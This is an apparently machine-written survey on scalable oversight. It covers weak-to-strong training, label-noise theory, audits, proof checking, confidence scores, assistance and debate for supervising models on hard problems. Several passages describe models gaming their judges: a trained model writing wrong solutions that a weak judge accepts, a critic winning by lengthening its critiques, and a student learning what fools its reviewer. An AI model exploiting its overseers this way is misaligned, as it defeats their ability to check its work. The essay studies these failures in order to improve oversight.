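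One could keep only the labels the supervisor is most confident about. Burns and colleagues tried this with small models as supervisors, keeping the most confident 5% to 20% of labels in each class. Filtering helped when only about 60% of the labels were right, but stopped helping once accuracy reached 70% to 80%. These supervisors' confidence was generally a good guide to their accuracy, but we can't assume the same of a person who finds a flawed proof convincing.

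Agreement between supervisors is another common test of easiness, but filtering by it concentrates the errors in the hard inputs that remain. If three reviewers make systematic errors in both directions and we keep only their unanimous labels, we drop most of the hard solutions, but 77% of the remaining hard labels are wrong, compared with 60% for a single reviewer. If the three reviewers err in one direction, most of the hard flawed solutions stay in the data, practically all with the wrong label.

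Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues (2026) provide a second test in *DC-W2S*. They trained a model to judge individual steps in reasoning about how switching off one gene affects another. Several automatic supervisors labelled each step. The researchers then separated out the labels for steps where the supervisors agreed and also tended to agree on the most similar steps. These made up about 62% of the labels.

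Chan and colleagues used the trained model to choose the best of eight answers to questions about a type of cell that was absent from its training. With only the most reliable labels, the chosen answers had an F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) of about 64%, nearly the same as with all labels. Dropping more than a third of the labels therefore saved effort but made little difference to the result. In some settings, adding back the least reliable labels helped. Chan and colleagues suggest that some of the steps with those labels were hard rather than wrongly labelled.

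These supervisors also knew the true final answer to each question when they judged the steps that led to it, an advantage that reviewers of hard solutions lack.

In another test, Burns and colleagues had GPT-4 rate difficulty by comparing pairs of examples and picking the easier one. Its ratings matched human difficulty levels fairly well for mathematics problems, but less well for some language tasks. In those tasks it tended to rate longer questions as harder, although the extra context could make them easier for small models.

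### Training a strong student on weak labels

Most of the work by Burns and colleagues keeps the supervisor's labels on all inputs and asks how far a stronger student can rise above them. In *weak-to-strong training*, a small model stands in for the human supervisor:

1. Train a small model on true labels. This is the weak supervisor.
2. Let it label new examples, and train a larger model on those labels.
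3. Train another copy of the larger model on true labels, to find out how well it could do.

The *performance gap recovered* measures how much of the possible improvement the student achieves:

(student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (accuracy with true labels − supervisor's accuracy).

A student that only matches its supervisor scores 0%, and one that does as well as with true labels scores 100%.

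With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, ordinary training recovered about 25% of the gap on the median of 22 language tasks. A *confidence loss* raised this to nearly 80%. This loss replaces each training label with a mixture of the supervisor's label and the student's own current answer, which reduces the penalty for disagreeing with the supervisor when the student is confident. According to OpenAI's *weak to strong generalization*, a summary of the same research, GPT-4 trained this way by a GPT-2-level model typically performed between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on language tasks.

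However, ordinary training gave relatively poor results for reward models, which predict which of two answers a person would prefer. In chess, training on labels from much weaker supervisors sometimes made students worse than the same model without any training on the puzzles.

Burns and colleagues also note that with unlimited data, a student that simply fits the labels should imitate its supervisor perfectly and recover none of the gap. This matches the earlier result that a flexible student ends up with the reviewer's most probable verdict on every solution. Real students avoid this partly because their training stops early. When the gap between student and supervisor was large, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the data. Stopping at the best point would have recovered about 15 percentage points more of the gap on language tasks, but finding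 that point requires true labels.

A supervisor can also be weak because the material is unfamiliar. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) used supervisors trained on ordinary photographs to label images with 19 kinds of corruption. For 11 of the 19, the student was less accurate than its supervisor. Their remedy first trains the student on images that several supervisors label identically, then adds the rest while learning how much weight to give each supervisor. They report large improvements over other methods, but we can't tell how much came from starting with easy images, because the remedy also weights the supervisors.

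### Do a small model's errors resemble a person's?

The experiments are informative about human supervision only if small models make errors like people's. Burns and colleagues tested how much the type of error matters by varying it while holding the supervisor's accuracy fixed.

In one experiment, the supervisors were simple classifiers that used only some of the student's features, so the student could reproduce all their mistakes. The students improved very little on their supervisors. The researchers then generated labels of the same accuracy by flipping true labels at random, and students trained on these became much more accurate than the labels. When the researchers added random errors to one simple classifier's labels, the student recovered roughly that classifier's original accuracy, because it removed the random errors but kept the systematic ones.

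They also created several artificial supervisors for real language tasks. One mislabelled the examples with the longest text, which is a crude version of errors that increase with difficulty. Another mislabelled the examples on which a strong model trained on true labels was least confident. Although all the supervisors were equally accurate, the share of the gap that students recovered varied widely. Students learned the errors on long texts especially quickly.

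An extreme test made the supervisor trivial to imitate by including its answer in each question. Ordinary training then recovered 0.2% of the gap on average, compared with about 20% without the answer included. With the confidence loss, the share recovered fell from about 80% to 4.6%.

In experiments by Burns and colleagues, larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller students did, even though they had trained on the same labels. The supervisors were small models. Burns and colleagues did not compare these models' errors with human ones, and they list tests with human supervisors, such as third-grade pupils, as future work. But they point out that language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, so future models will probably be very good at predicting what people will say. Such a student could easily learn the errors of a reviewer who passes whatever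 looks sound. Weak-to-strong experiments with small models as supervisors may therefore be too optimistic about human supervision.

### Which errors a student inherits

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, work out the theory for linear students and squared error. If a student learns the closest approximation to its supervisor that its features allow, then

student's error = part of the truth it cannot represent + part of the supervisor's error it can represent,

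where each part is an average of squares. In one of their examples, two sets of supervisors have the same average squared error of 5. The student's error is 3 with one set and 6 with the other, depending on whether it can represent the larger component of their errors.

The linear model of soundness and appearance gives an even sharper contrast. If three students train on all 1,000 labels from the reviewer with systematic errors in both directions, the result depends on their features:

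| Features the student can use | Learned score | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Soundness only | 0.728 · s | 0 |
| Appearance only | 0.808 · p | 200 |
| Both | 0.38 · s + 0.58 · p | 200 |

The student that can use only soundness cannot represent the reviewer's mistakes on hard solutions, so it averages them out. The more flexible student, which has both features, does worse because it can represent the mistakes and learns them. A more capable student therefore doesn't always learn better from a fallible reviewer. Even if it can recognise sound proofs, it fits these labels best by predicting what will fool the reviewer, when it can do that too.

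This also means that the most accurate supervisor isn't necessarily the best teacher. In simulations by Li and Cai, supervisors' accuracy and their value to the student had a rank correlation of 0.70 when the errors had no structure, but only 0.34 when they did. It is impossible to tell from unlabelled data which supervisor is better for the student. Li and Cai construct two worlds in which the inputs, the supervisors and the trained students are identical, yet training on one supervisor's labels reduces squared error by 3 in one world and increases it by 1 in the other. Telling the worlds apart requires correct labels, although not necessarily many.

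The exact results apply to linear students with fixed features, and all the experiments are synthetic. Li and Cai leave open how often accuracy and value diverge in practice.

### Correction by neighbours

Another line of theory, which doesn't assume that the student is linear, explains how a student can correct its supervisor. *Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis* (2025) describes two effects. In *pseudolabel correction*, the student gives the right answer on inputs whose labels are wrong. In *coverage expansion*, it generalizes to inputs that have no labels, which is what we hope for when we drop the labels on hard inputs.

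Both can work through neighbouring inputs. Chan and colleagues, building on *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* by Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), describe the favourable case as one where wrong labels are sparse and have correctly labelled neighbours. If a student gives similar inputs the same label, it can't copy an isolated mistake without contradicting the labels around it. The version they prove requires that right and wrong labels lie close together, that the student treats most neighbours alike, and that neighbours share a true class, which is the clusterability assumption from the earlier sections.

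Errors that cluster on hard inputs can break the first of these conditions. Suppose that a share h of a hard solution's neighbours are also hard, and that all of them share its true class. With the reviewer who misjudges 2% of easy solutions and 60% of hard ones, the expected share of wrong labels among the neighbours is

0.02 + 0.58 · h.

This exceeds one half only if more than 83% of the neighbours are hard. For a flawed solution judged by the reviewer who errs in one direction, the share is 0.09 + 0.81 · h, so the neighbours mislead the student once slightly more than half of them are hard. Moderate clustering may therefore mislead the student with this reviewer but not with the other.

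Dropping the hard labels removes this problem, since the prediction then depends only on easy neighbours. But a hard solution may have no easy neighbours, or its easy neighbours may belong to the wrong class, as with anchor hallucination. Chan and colleagues had a similar problem because steps with similar wording sometimes concerned unrelated biology, so they also required neighbouring steps to involve similar genes. Someone who knows which features make a proof valid could do the same for mathematics, but they would be supplying the missing knowledge themselves.

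Other theory puts the conditions on the supervisor. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) concludes from its error bounds that the supervisor must be accurate and well calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match how often it is right. It also warns against training the student on weak labels for too long. The reviewer with systematic errors in both directions is poorly calibrated on hard solutions, since none of those with a 60% chance of being labeled "correct" is actually correct.

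### Letting the student rewrite the labels

*Label refinement* uses the student's knowledge more directly. The student receives some of the supervisor's labelled examples, infers the task, and produces new labels for training. In theory this could filter out the supervisor's mistakes, but *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues, 2025) shows that some error can remain however much data there is.

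They assume that a model has learned many hidden *concepts*, which are different ways of producing an answer, and that aligning the model changes only how often it uses each one. When the student reads labelled examples, it updates its belief about the intended concept. In simplified form,

probability of a concept after the examples ∝ its probability before × how well it explains the examples.

Examples with only easy solutions fit the concepts "sound" and "looks sound" equally well, so they don't change the student's belief about which is correct. If the examples include hard solutions labelled by a reviewer who makes systematic errors, they push the student towards "looks sound".

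Somerstep and colleagues prove that, in this framework, neither refinement nor ordinary training on weak labels generally converges to the right answers. They also describe an idealised procedure that does converge, so the necessary information isn't entirely lost. But their framework assumes that the mathematical form of each concept is known, and they say the procedure may be impractical for tasks such as mathematical reasoning. The procedure works by assuming more about the structure of the truth, and a student also needs such assumptions to extend easy labels to hard inputs.

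### Letting the student choose which labels to ignore

A more practical approach is to drop the supervisor's labels on questions the student can already answer, rather than on questions that are hard for the supervisor. Lang, Huang and Li (2026), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, train a classifier to predict whether the student will answer a question correctly. If the predicted chance is above 80%, the student trains on its own answer. Otherwise, it trains on the supervisor's label, adjusted slightly towards the labels of similar questions.

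This could help with the solutions that the reviewer gets wrong, if the student can judge them. Lang, Huang and Li tested it on three sets of questions, with a supervisor of 1.8 billion parameters and a student of 14 billion. The table shows the share of the performance gap that the student recovered. In the middle column, the student learned to predict what it knew but still trained on all the supervisor's labels.

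| Questions | Ordinary training | Prediction without selection | Selective training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science (SciQ) | 45% | 64% | 71% |
| Yes-or-no reading questions (BoolQ) | 18% | 33% | 41% |
| Everyday reasoning about a text (CosmosQA) | 21% | 30% | 45% |

Selective training raised accuracy by about 2.5 percentage points on each set. But on the first two sets, most of the improvement also appears in the middle column, where the student trained on every label. Measuring the student's knowledge required training it on true answers from another collection of science questions, which probably accounts for part of the gain.

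The classifier also has to recognise which questions the student can answer when the material is unfamiliar and harder. Lang, Huang and Li measured how often it ranked a question the student could answer above one it couldn't, where guessing would give 50%. After training on the science questions in the other collection, it scored 89% on SciQ but only 48% on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems that were much harder for the student. On GSM8K, it was therefore no better than chance at deciding which of the supervisor's labels to ignore. Training it with true answers from GSM8K itself raised the score to only 69%.

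## Can better oversight of hard inputs restore the conditions?

To get outside evidence about hard solutions, someone has to measure the reviewer's error rate on them, replace the reviewer's verdicts, or help the reviewer reach better ones. Labels on easy inputs and the student's own answers don't provide this evidence.

### Auditing a sample

In the earlier example of two worlds with identical labels, the reviewer misjudges 60% of hard solutions in one and 40% in the other. An expert whose verdicts we trust can tell the worlds apart by checking some hard solutions and counting the reviewer's mistakes. If more than half of the verdicts are wrong, we conclude that the error rate is 60%, and otherwise that it is 40%. To distinguish an error rate e from 1 − e, the expert has to check about

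n = z² · e · (1 − e) / (e − ½)²

solutions, where z is 1.645 if we accept a 5% risk of a wrong conclusion in either world. For e = 0.6, n is 65. We would expect 39 mistakes in the first world and 26 in the second.

The number of checks needed rises steeply as the error rate approaches one half. It takes about 270 checks to tell a 55% error rate from a 45% one, and about 6,800 to tell 51% from 49%. These close cases matter just as much, because a student can learn the wrong verdict at 51% as well as at 60%.

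Only a fifth of the solutions are hard, so an expert who samples at random from all of them must check about 325 to find 65 hard ones. Someone must also recognise which of the 325 were hard for the reviewer. If nobody can, the expert has to distinguish an overall error rate of 13.6% from one of 9.6%, which takes about 690 checks.

If a model can predict the reviewer's most probable verdict on each solution, checking that verdict on one hard solution would show which world we are in, because it is wrong on every hard solution in the first world and right on every one in the second. This works only because all hard solutions in the example are alike in this respect. If unfamiliar shortcuts mislead a reviewer but gaps in long arguments do not, each kind of difficulty needs its own audit.

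The table shows how the number of checks grows if the hard solutions split into equal groups, each with an error rate of either 60% or 40%. To keep the risk of even one wrong conclusion at about 5%, each group needs more checks as the number of groups rises.

| Groups of hard solutions | Checks per group | Hard solutions checked | Solutions checked if drawn at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65 | 65 | 325 |
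| 2 | 93 | 186 | 930 |
| 5 | 130 | 650 | 3,250 |
| 10 | 160 | 1,600 | 8,000 |

Correct and flawed solutions can also form two such groups. The reviewer who errs in one direction misjudges 2% of hard correct solutions and 90% of hard flawed ones, or 46% of hard solutions overall. Auditors who checked 65 hard solutions and only counted mistakes would find about 30 and conclude that this reviewer is usually right. If they counted mistakes on correct and flawed solutions separately, they would see that the reviewer had passed about 29 of the 32 flawed ones.

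Experts also make mistakes on hard material, as the errors in FrontierMath showed. If the expert is wrong on a fifth of hard solutions, independently of the reviewer, the expert and reviewer disagree on 56% of them in the first world and 44% in the second. Telling the two worlds apart then takes about 185 checks instead of 65. If the expert shares the reviewer's misconceptions, more checks don't help.

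In some fields, later outcomes, such as a program failing in use, can replace the expert. If only approved programs are used, however, outcomes reveal wrong approvals but not wrong rejections. That is enough to expose a reviewer who approves whatever looks sound, though a rare fault may take years to appear.

An audit makes the reviewer's labels usable without changing them, because it supplies the hard group's own error rate for the correction formula. The checked solutions act as anchor points from the hard group, and these points could not be identified from the noisy labels. Im and Grigas likewise see their lower bound as a reason to use clean samples.

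### Checking by machine

With a machine check, errors no longer depend on what the reviewer finds difficult. A proof assistant is a program that accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from stated rules, so it doesn't miss a bad step in a nine-page argument the way a tired reader might. If the proof assistant's errors are negligible, the error rate is close to zero for every input and all the conditions on the labels hold. But someone has to write the proof in a formal language, and the check covers only the formal statement, which may differ from the one they meant to prove.

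Tests of a program are less complete. If a flaw affects a share d of possible inputs, the program passes k randomly chosen tests with probability

(1 − d)ᵏ.

With 34 tests, the average per problem in the programming task that Wen and colleagues used, a flaw affecting 10% of inputs goes unnoticed 3% of the time, and a flaw affecting 1% of inputs goes unnoticed 71% of the time. The assumption of class-level noise therefore fails here too, and the tests make systematic errors on rare flaws. But random tests are independent, unlike reviewers who share a blind spot, so adding more tests helps. The flaw affecting 1% of inputs goes unnoticed slightly less than half the time with 69 tests, and 5% of the time with 300. This advantage disappears if people write the tests and overlook the same cases as the programmer.

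For problems with a single final answer, a program can compare that answer with a reference. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on competition-style mathematics. Its accuracy on new problems peaked at 77.3% when the reward came from an answer checker and at 72.6% when it came from a weaker language model acting as judge.

A correct final answer doesn't show that the reasoning behind it was sound. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) examines solutions to science problems that avoid the analysis the problem was meant to test, for example by narrowing down a number by repeated trials. Model judges can look for such shortcuts, but they miss the shortcuts on problems beyond their own ability. So when the method matters as well as the answer, errors again grow with difficulty. The judges also differ in strictness. On the same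 300 solutions, judges based on Gemini and Claude each flagged about 26%, while one based on GPT-5.2 flagged 46.4%.

### Relabelling only the doubtful solutions

If trusted labels are expensive, it makes sense to spend them where the reviewer's labels are least informative. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Bounded Instance- and Label-dependent Label Noise*, do this for two classes. They assume that the two error rates at any input add up to less than one, and that someone knows an upper limit for each rate. The identity linking the clean and noisy posteriors then gives two rules:

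- If n(x) is above (1 + highest ρ₋) / 2, the solution is probably correct.
- If n(x) is below (1 − highest ρ₊) / 2, the solution is probably flawed.

The first rule holds because if a solution's clean posterior is at most one half, its noisy posterior is at most (1 − ρ₊(x) + ρ₋(x)) / 2, which can't exceed the cutoff. The second follows the same way.

For the reviewer with systematic errors in both directions, both limits are 60%, so the cutoffs are 0.80 and 0.20. The rules correctly classify all 800 easy solutions, including the 16 that the reviewer mislabelled, and leave the 200 hard ones undecided. For the reviewer who errs in one direction, the cutoffs are 0.95 and 0.49, and only the 100 hard flawed solutions remain undecided.

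Cheng and colleagues then have people relabel a random sample of the undecided inputs, and assume the new labels are right. If an expert relabels 20 of 200 hard solutions, each counts about ten times in training to make up for the 180 that were not relabelled. Without relabelling, the student would learn only from easy solutions.

The method depends on the upper limits being high enough. If an analyst assumed that the first reviewer errs at most 15% of the time, the cutoffs would be 0.575 and 0.425. The method would then accept hard flawed solutions, at 0.60, as correct and reject hard correct ones, at 0.40, as flawed. All 200 hard verdicts would be wrong, and nobody would recheck them. Using the anchor-point estimate of 2% as the limit would have the same effect. Cheng and colleagues also propose a way to select inputs without knowing the limits, but in this example an analyst can't tell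 from the labels alone whether 0.60 means "correct" or "flawed". An audit could supply a safe limit.

A high limit can also cause unnecessary relabelling. For the reviewer whose error rate rises to 40%, the cutoffs are 0.70 and 0.30, so the method sends all 200 hard solutions for relabelling, even though enough of the reviewer's own labels would have worked just as well.

### Asking how sure the reviewer is

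Reviewers could also report how confident they are in each verdict. Berthon, Han and colleagues (2020), in *Confidence Scores Make Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning Possible*, define a confidence score r(x) as the probability that the given label is correct for that input. From it they calculate the chance that an input of class i receives the right label:

Tᵢᵢ(x) = r(x) · P(label i | x) / P(class i | x).

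One network estimates the noisy posterior in the numerator, and the classifier being trained estimates the clean posterior in the denominator. The method updates both the matrix and the classifier during training. With more than two classes, Berthon and colleagues also assume that wrong labels fall on the other classes in fixed proportions, which they estimate from anchor points. With two classes, only one wrong label is possible, so neither this assumption nor those anchor points are necessary.

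On Clothing1M, the million shopping pictures mentioned earlier, the method reached 73.4% accuracy, compared with 60.6% for forward correction and 70.1% for the best alternative. But the sellers' keywords came without confidence scores, so Berthon and colleagues produced the scores with a network trained on the dataset's hand-corrected labels. Those trusted labels probably account for some of the gain.

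If every solution is either correct or flawed, an exact score is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. A reviewer who could give such scores would already know which solutions are correct. Real scores are averages over solutions that look alike to the reviewer, and they can mislead in two ways.

One problem is overconfidence. Suppose the reviewer with systematic errors in both directions reports 90% confidence in verdicts on hard inputs, but only 40% of them are right. The method then treats these labels as nearly reliable, and the student learns the mistakes. Berthon and colleagues found that their method tolerated inaccurate scores, but they tested this by adding random errors that averaged zero before clipping, whereas consistent overconfidence on hard inputs doesn't average out.

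Confidence scores can also be right on average without identifying the mistakes. The reviewer who errs in one direction approves 616 of the 1,000 solutions, of which 490 are correct. If they report 80% confidence in every approval, their confidence matches their accuracy, but it doesn't separate the 90 hard flawed solutions from the rest. If they could tell which solutions are hard, even without seeing the flaws, they could report 92% confidence in easy approvals and 52% in hard ones. They could then abstain on the 188 hard solutions they would otherwise approve and send them to an expert.

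Model judges can confidently make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that on 82 of 83 confident errors by one judge model, Jev, the median verdict of three stronger language models was the same wrong answer. The paper counts a verdict as wrong if it differs from the reference label, so some of the labels may be at fault. Even so, a second opinion from another model would rarely have flagged these verdicts.

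Passing a machine's uncertain cases to people works only if people can judge them. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) found that, for checking facts in AI output, combining AI and human ratings based on the AI's confidence was better than relying on either alone. But cases that are hard for a machine may also be hard for people. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), people working alone were right on only 28.4% of the questions on which the AI had low confidence, while the AI was right on 37.7%.

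### Giving the reviewer help

Assistance tries to lower the error rate itself, ideally to below one half on every solution. Take the hard flawed solutions and the reviewer who errs in one direction. If an assistant makes the flaw clear in a share s of cases where this reviewer would otherwise miss it, the reviewer still passes a share of

0.9 · (1 − s)

of them. This falls below one half once s exceeds 44%. At 40%, the assistant would prevent many mistakes, but the student could still learn to pass every hard flawed solution. The assistant must also not talk the reviewer out of too many correct verdicts. This reviewer starts by rejecting 2% of correct solutions, and false objections would have to turn 49% of the right approvals into rejections before rejection became the more probable verdict.

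Trials so far suggest that people follow an AI's advice more readily than they correct it. When Xu and colleagues showed participants the AI's two most probable answers in cases where it was unsure, participants' accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the AI's own. They improved mainly by adopting correct suggestions rather than by overriding wrong ones. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), a larger study with 416 raters and 35,613 judgments, found that assisted raters corrected the AI's errors less often, even when their overall accuracy rose.

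This is a problem for training even if average accuracy improves. If the AI is also wrong about hard flawed solutions, its advice could remove the reviewer's scattered mistakes on easy solutions, which a student would have averaged out anyway, while making the mistakes on hard ones more consistent.

Jain and colleagues found that people relied too much on an assistant that displayed its verdict, explanation and confidence, and that their trust was more appropriate when it showed only search results and evidence. Still, *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies in which the assistance tested gave people no overall advantage over consulting a strong model. That model was already highly accurate, which left little room to improve.

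### Breaking a solution into steps

A reviewer who can't follow nine pages may be able to check one line at a time. Suppose someone splits a hard proof into m steps that are all easy, and the reviewer rejects the proof if any step looks wrong. Take the easy error rates of the reviewer who errs in one direction, 9% for flawed steps and 2% for sound ones. A proof with one bad step then passes at most 9% of the time, instead of 90%. But a correct proof passes only if the reviewer accepts every step, so its error rate is

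1 − 0.98ᵐ.

If a reviewer has an independent 2% chance of wrongly rejecting each correct step, the chance of rejecting a correct proof is 33% for 20 steps and passes one half at 35 steps. Splitting proofs into steps can therefore replace systematic acceptance of flawed proofs with systematic rejection of correct ones. If three reviewers check each step and make independent mistakes, a majority vote on every step lowers the chance of rejecting a correct 35-step proof to about 4%.

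The calculation assumes that each flaw lies in one step and that a reviewer can see it there. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* describes a flaw that lies in no single step. A solution that finds a number by repeated trial can skip the required analysis even though every step is valid. When a program that looked for errors in individual steps was used to detect such shortcuts, only about 42% of the solutions it flagged contained one. Someone also has to divide the solution into steps, and an AI system that did so could hide a gap between them.

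### Debate

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge decides between them. Researchers hope that an opponent will point out a flaw the judge would have missed. They usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which one system argues for a single answer.

Early results on debate depended on what the judge could see. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Khan and colleagues that found gains when the judge could not read the relevant text. In another 2024 study, led by Kenton, judges saw the same information as the debaters, and the gains were weak or absent. The second setting is closer to that of a reviewer who has the whole proof but can't find the gap.

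Two later experiments tested people who may start with the wrong answer. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), debate raised people's accuracy on claims about COVID-19 from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy lowered it from 61.4% to 60.0%. Consultancy lowered accuracy most, from 65.5% to 52.6%, when the consultant argued against people with mainstream views.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose ten scientific and technological topics that few people know well. About half of the participants started with a false general belief, for example that supersonic airliners never existed. Participants were right 41.3% of the time before reading a debate, which is worse than guessing between the two answers, and 57.6% of the time afterwards. Consultancy made no significant difference.

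Debate thus lowered the average error rate from 58.7% to 42.4%, below the threshold of one half. But with that average, the error rate could still be above one half on anywhere from none to about 85% of the questions. It would be about 85% if the error rate were just above one half on those questions and zero on the rest, since 0.85 × 0.5 is about 42.4%.

Excluding less confident judgments improved accuracy, but the remaining judgments were still unreliable. Carro and colleagues pooled participants who had read debates, including those who later discussed them in groups. Accuracy was 61.3% for all judgments and 75.0% for those with a stated confidence of at least 85 out of 100. Only 27.6% of judgments met that threshold.

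Carro and colleagues gave model judges false beliefs through their instructions, and the judges mostly stayed wrong after reading debates. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1% and GPT-5.2's from 16.7% to 5.6%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. These results may partly reflect how closely the models follow instructions, so they are weaker evidence about models with mistaken beliefs of their own.

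Elasky and colleagues offer an explanation for such mixed results. In their version of debate, one model proposes an answer, a critic agrees or disagrees, and a weaker model judges whether the answer is correct. The table shows how often each judge could solve the tasks alone and how much debate improved its verdicts over consultancy, measured by the average F1 score for right and wrong answers.

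| Judge | Task | Solved by the judge alone | Gain from debate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Logic puzzles | 12.5% | 14.0 |
| Opus 4.5 | Logic puzzles | 28.8% | 15.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | Programming | 52.0% | −0.2 |
| gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 59.0% | 1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 65.2% | 7.3 to 14.0, depending on the prompt |

The two judges that found their tasks hardest gained a lot from debate, so it can help where a judge could rarely find the answer alone. But difficulty doesn't explain the whole pattern, since the best judge on programming also gained. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. With gpt-oss-20B, the share of correct verdicts that involved such checking fell from at least 67% under consultancy to at most 31% under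 debate. Five pairs of models are too few to establish a general rule.

In the three successful pairs, judges approved wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right ones about as often as before. A reviewer who passes whatever looks sound needs this kind of improvement, but lowering a 90% error rate by ten points would leave it at 80%, which is too high to change the student's verdicts on hard flawed solutions. The debates also exposed mismatches between tests and task descriptions in a programming benchmark, so they can help to check automated tests.

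Very weak judges may do better when the two models try to resolve their disagreements instead of debating. In *disagreement resolution*, the models work through their differences step by step. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), this beat debate by 6.3% on average for the weakest judges but did 3.7% and 2.8% worse for stronger ones. The comparison covers only one pair of debating models. An agreed answer can also mislead a judge who has little ability to check arguments, because two models with the same misconception will agree on it.

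Training adds pressure to exploit the judge's mistakes. In the experiment by Kenton and colleagues, a model trained on a weaker judge's verdicts earned rising rewards while its accuracy eventually fell, because it learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, recovering about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the answer checker, and stayed high for much longer. Weakening the judge further made it easier to exploit, but an additional round of debate made up for this.

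The critic could exploit the judge too. In early trials without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, which suggests the judge treated length as a sign of strength. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but they may also cut off explanations a judge needs on hard problems.

### The arrangements compared

In the table below, anchor points are "usable" if the error rates they reveal also apply to hard solutions. The last column describes the reviewer's labels, or the labels that replace them. None of the experiments with assistance or debate reports error rates for individual inputs, so the entries for those arrangements are partly based on judgment.

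| Arrangement | Class-level noise | Usable anchor points | Valid contamination model | Error below one half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More reviewers with the same blind spots | No | No | No | No |
| Easy labels only | Yes, among easy solutions | Only for easy solutions | Yes, among easy solutions | Yes, but no evidence on hard solutions |
| Audit with trusted labels | Within each audited group, if its solutions are alike | Yes, from the checked solutions | Within each such group | Shows where it fails, but doesn't lower it |
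| Trusted labels for doubtful solutions | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed | Yes, if the limits on error rates are valid |
| Complete machine check | Yes, with almost no errors | Yes | Yes | Yes, for the property checked |
| Incomplete tests | No | No | No | Only with enough independent tests |
| Accurate confidence scores | Not needed | Not needed with two classes | Not needed | Not needed |
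| Abstention on hard solutions | Yes, among the labels kept | Only for easy solutions | Yes, among the labels kept | Yes, if the reviewer recognises difficulty |
| Checking step by step | No | No | No | If flaws are local and the steps are few or checked repeatedly |
| Assistance or debate | No | No | No | On some inputs, but unproven for all |
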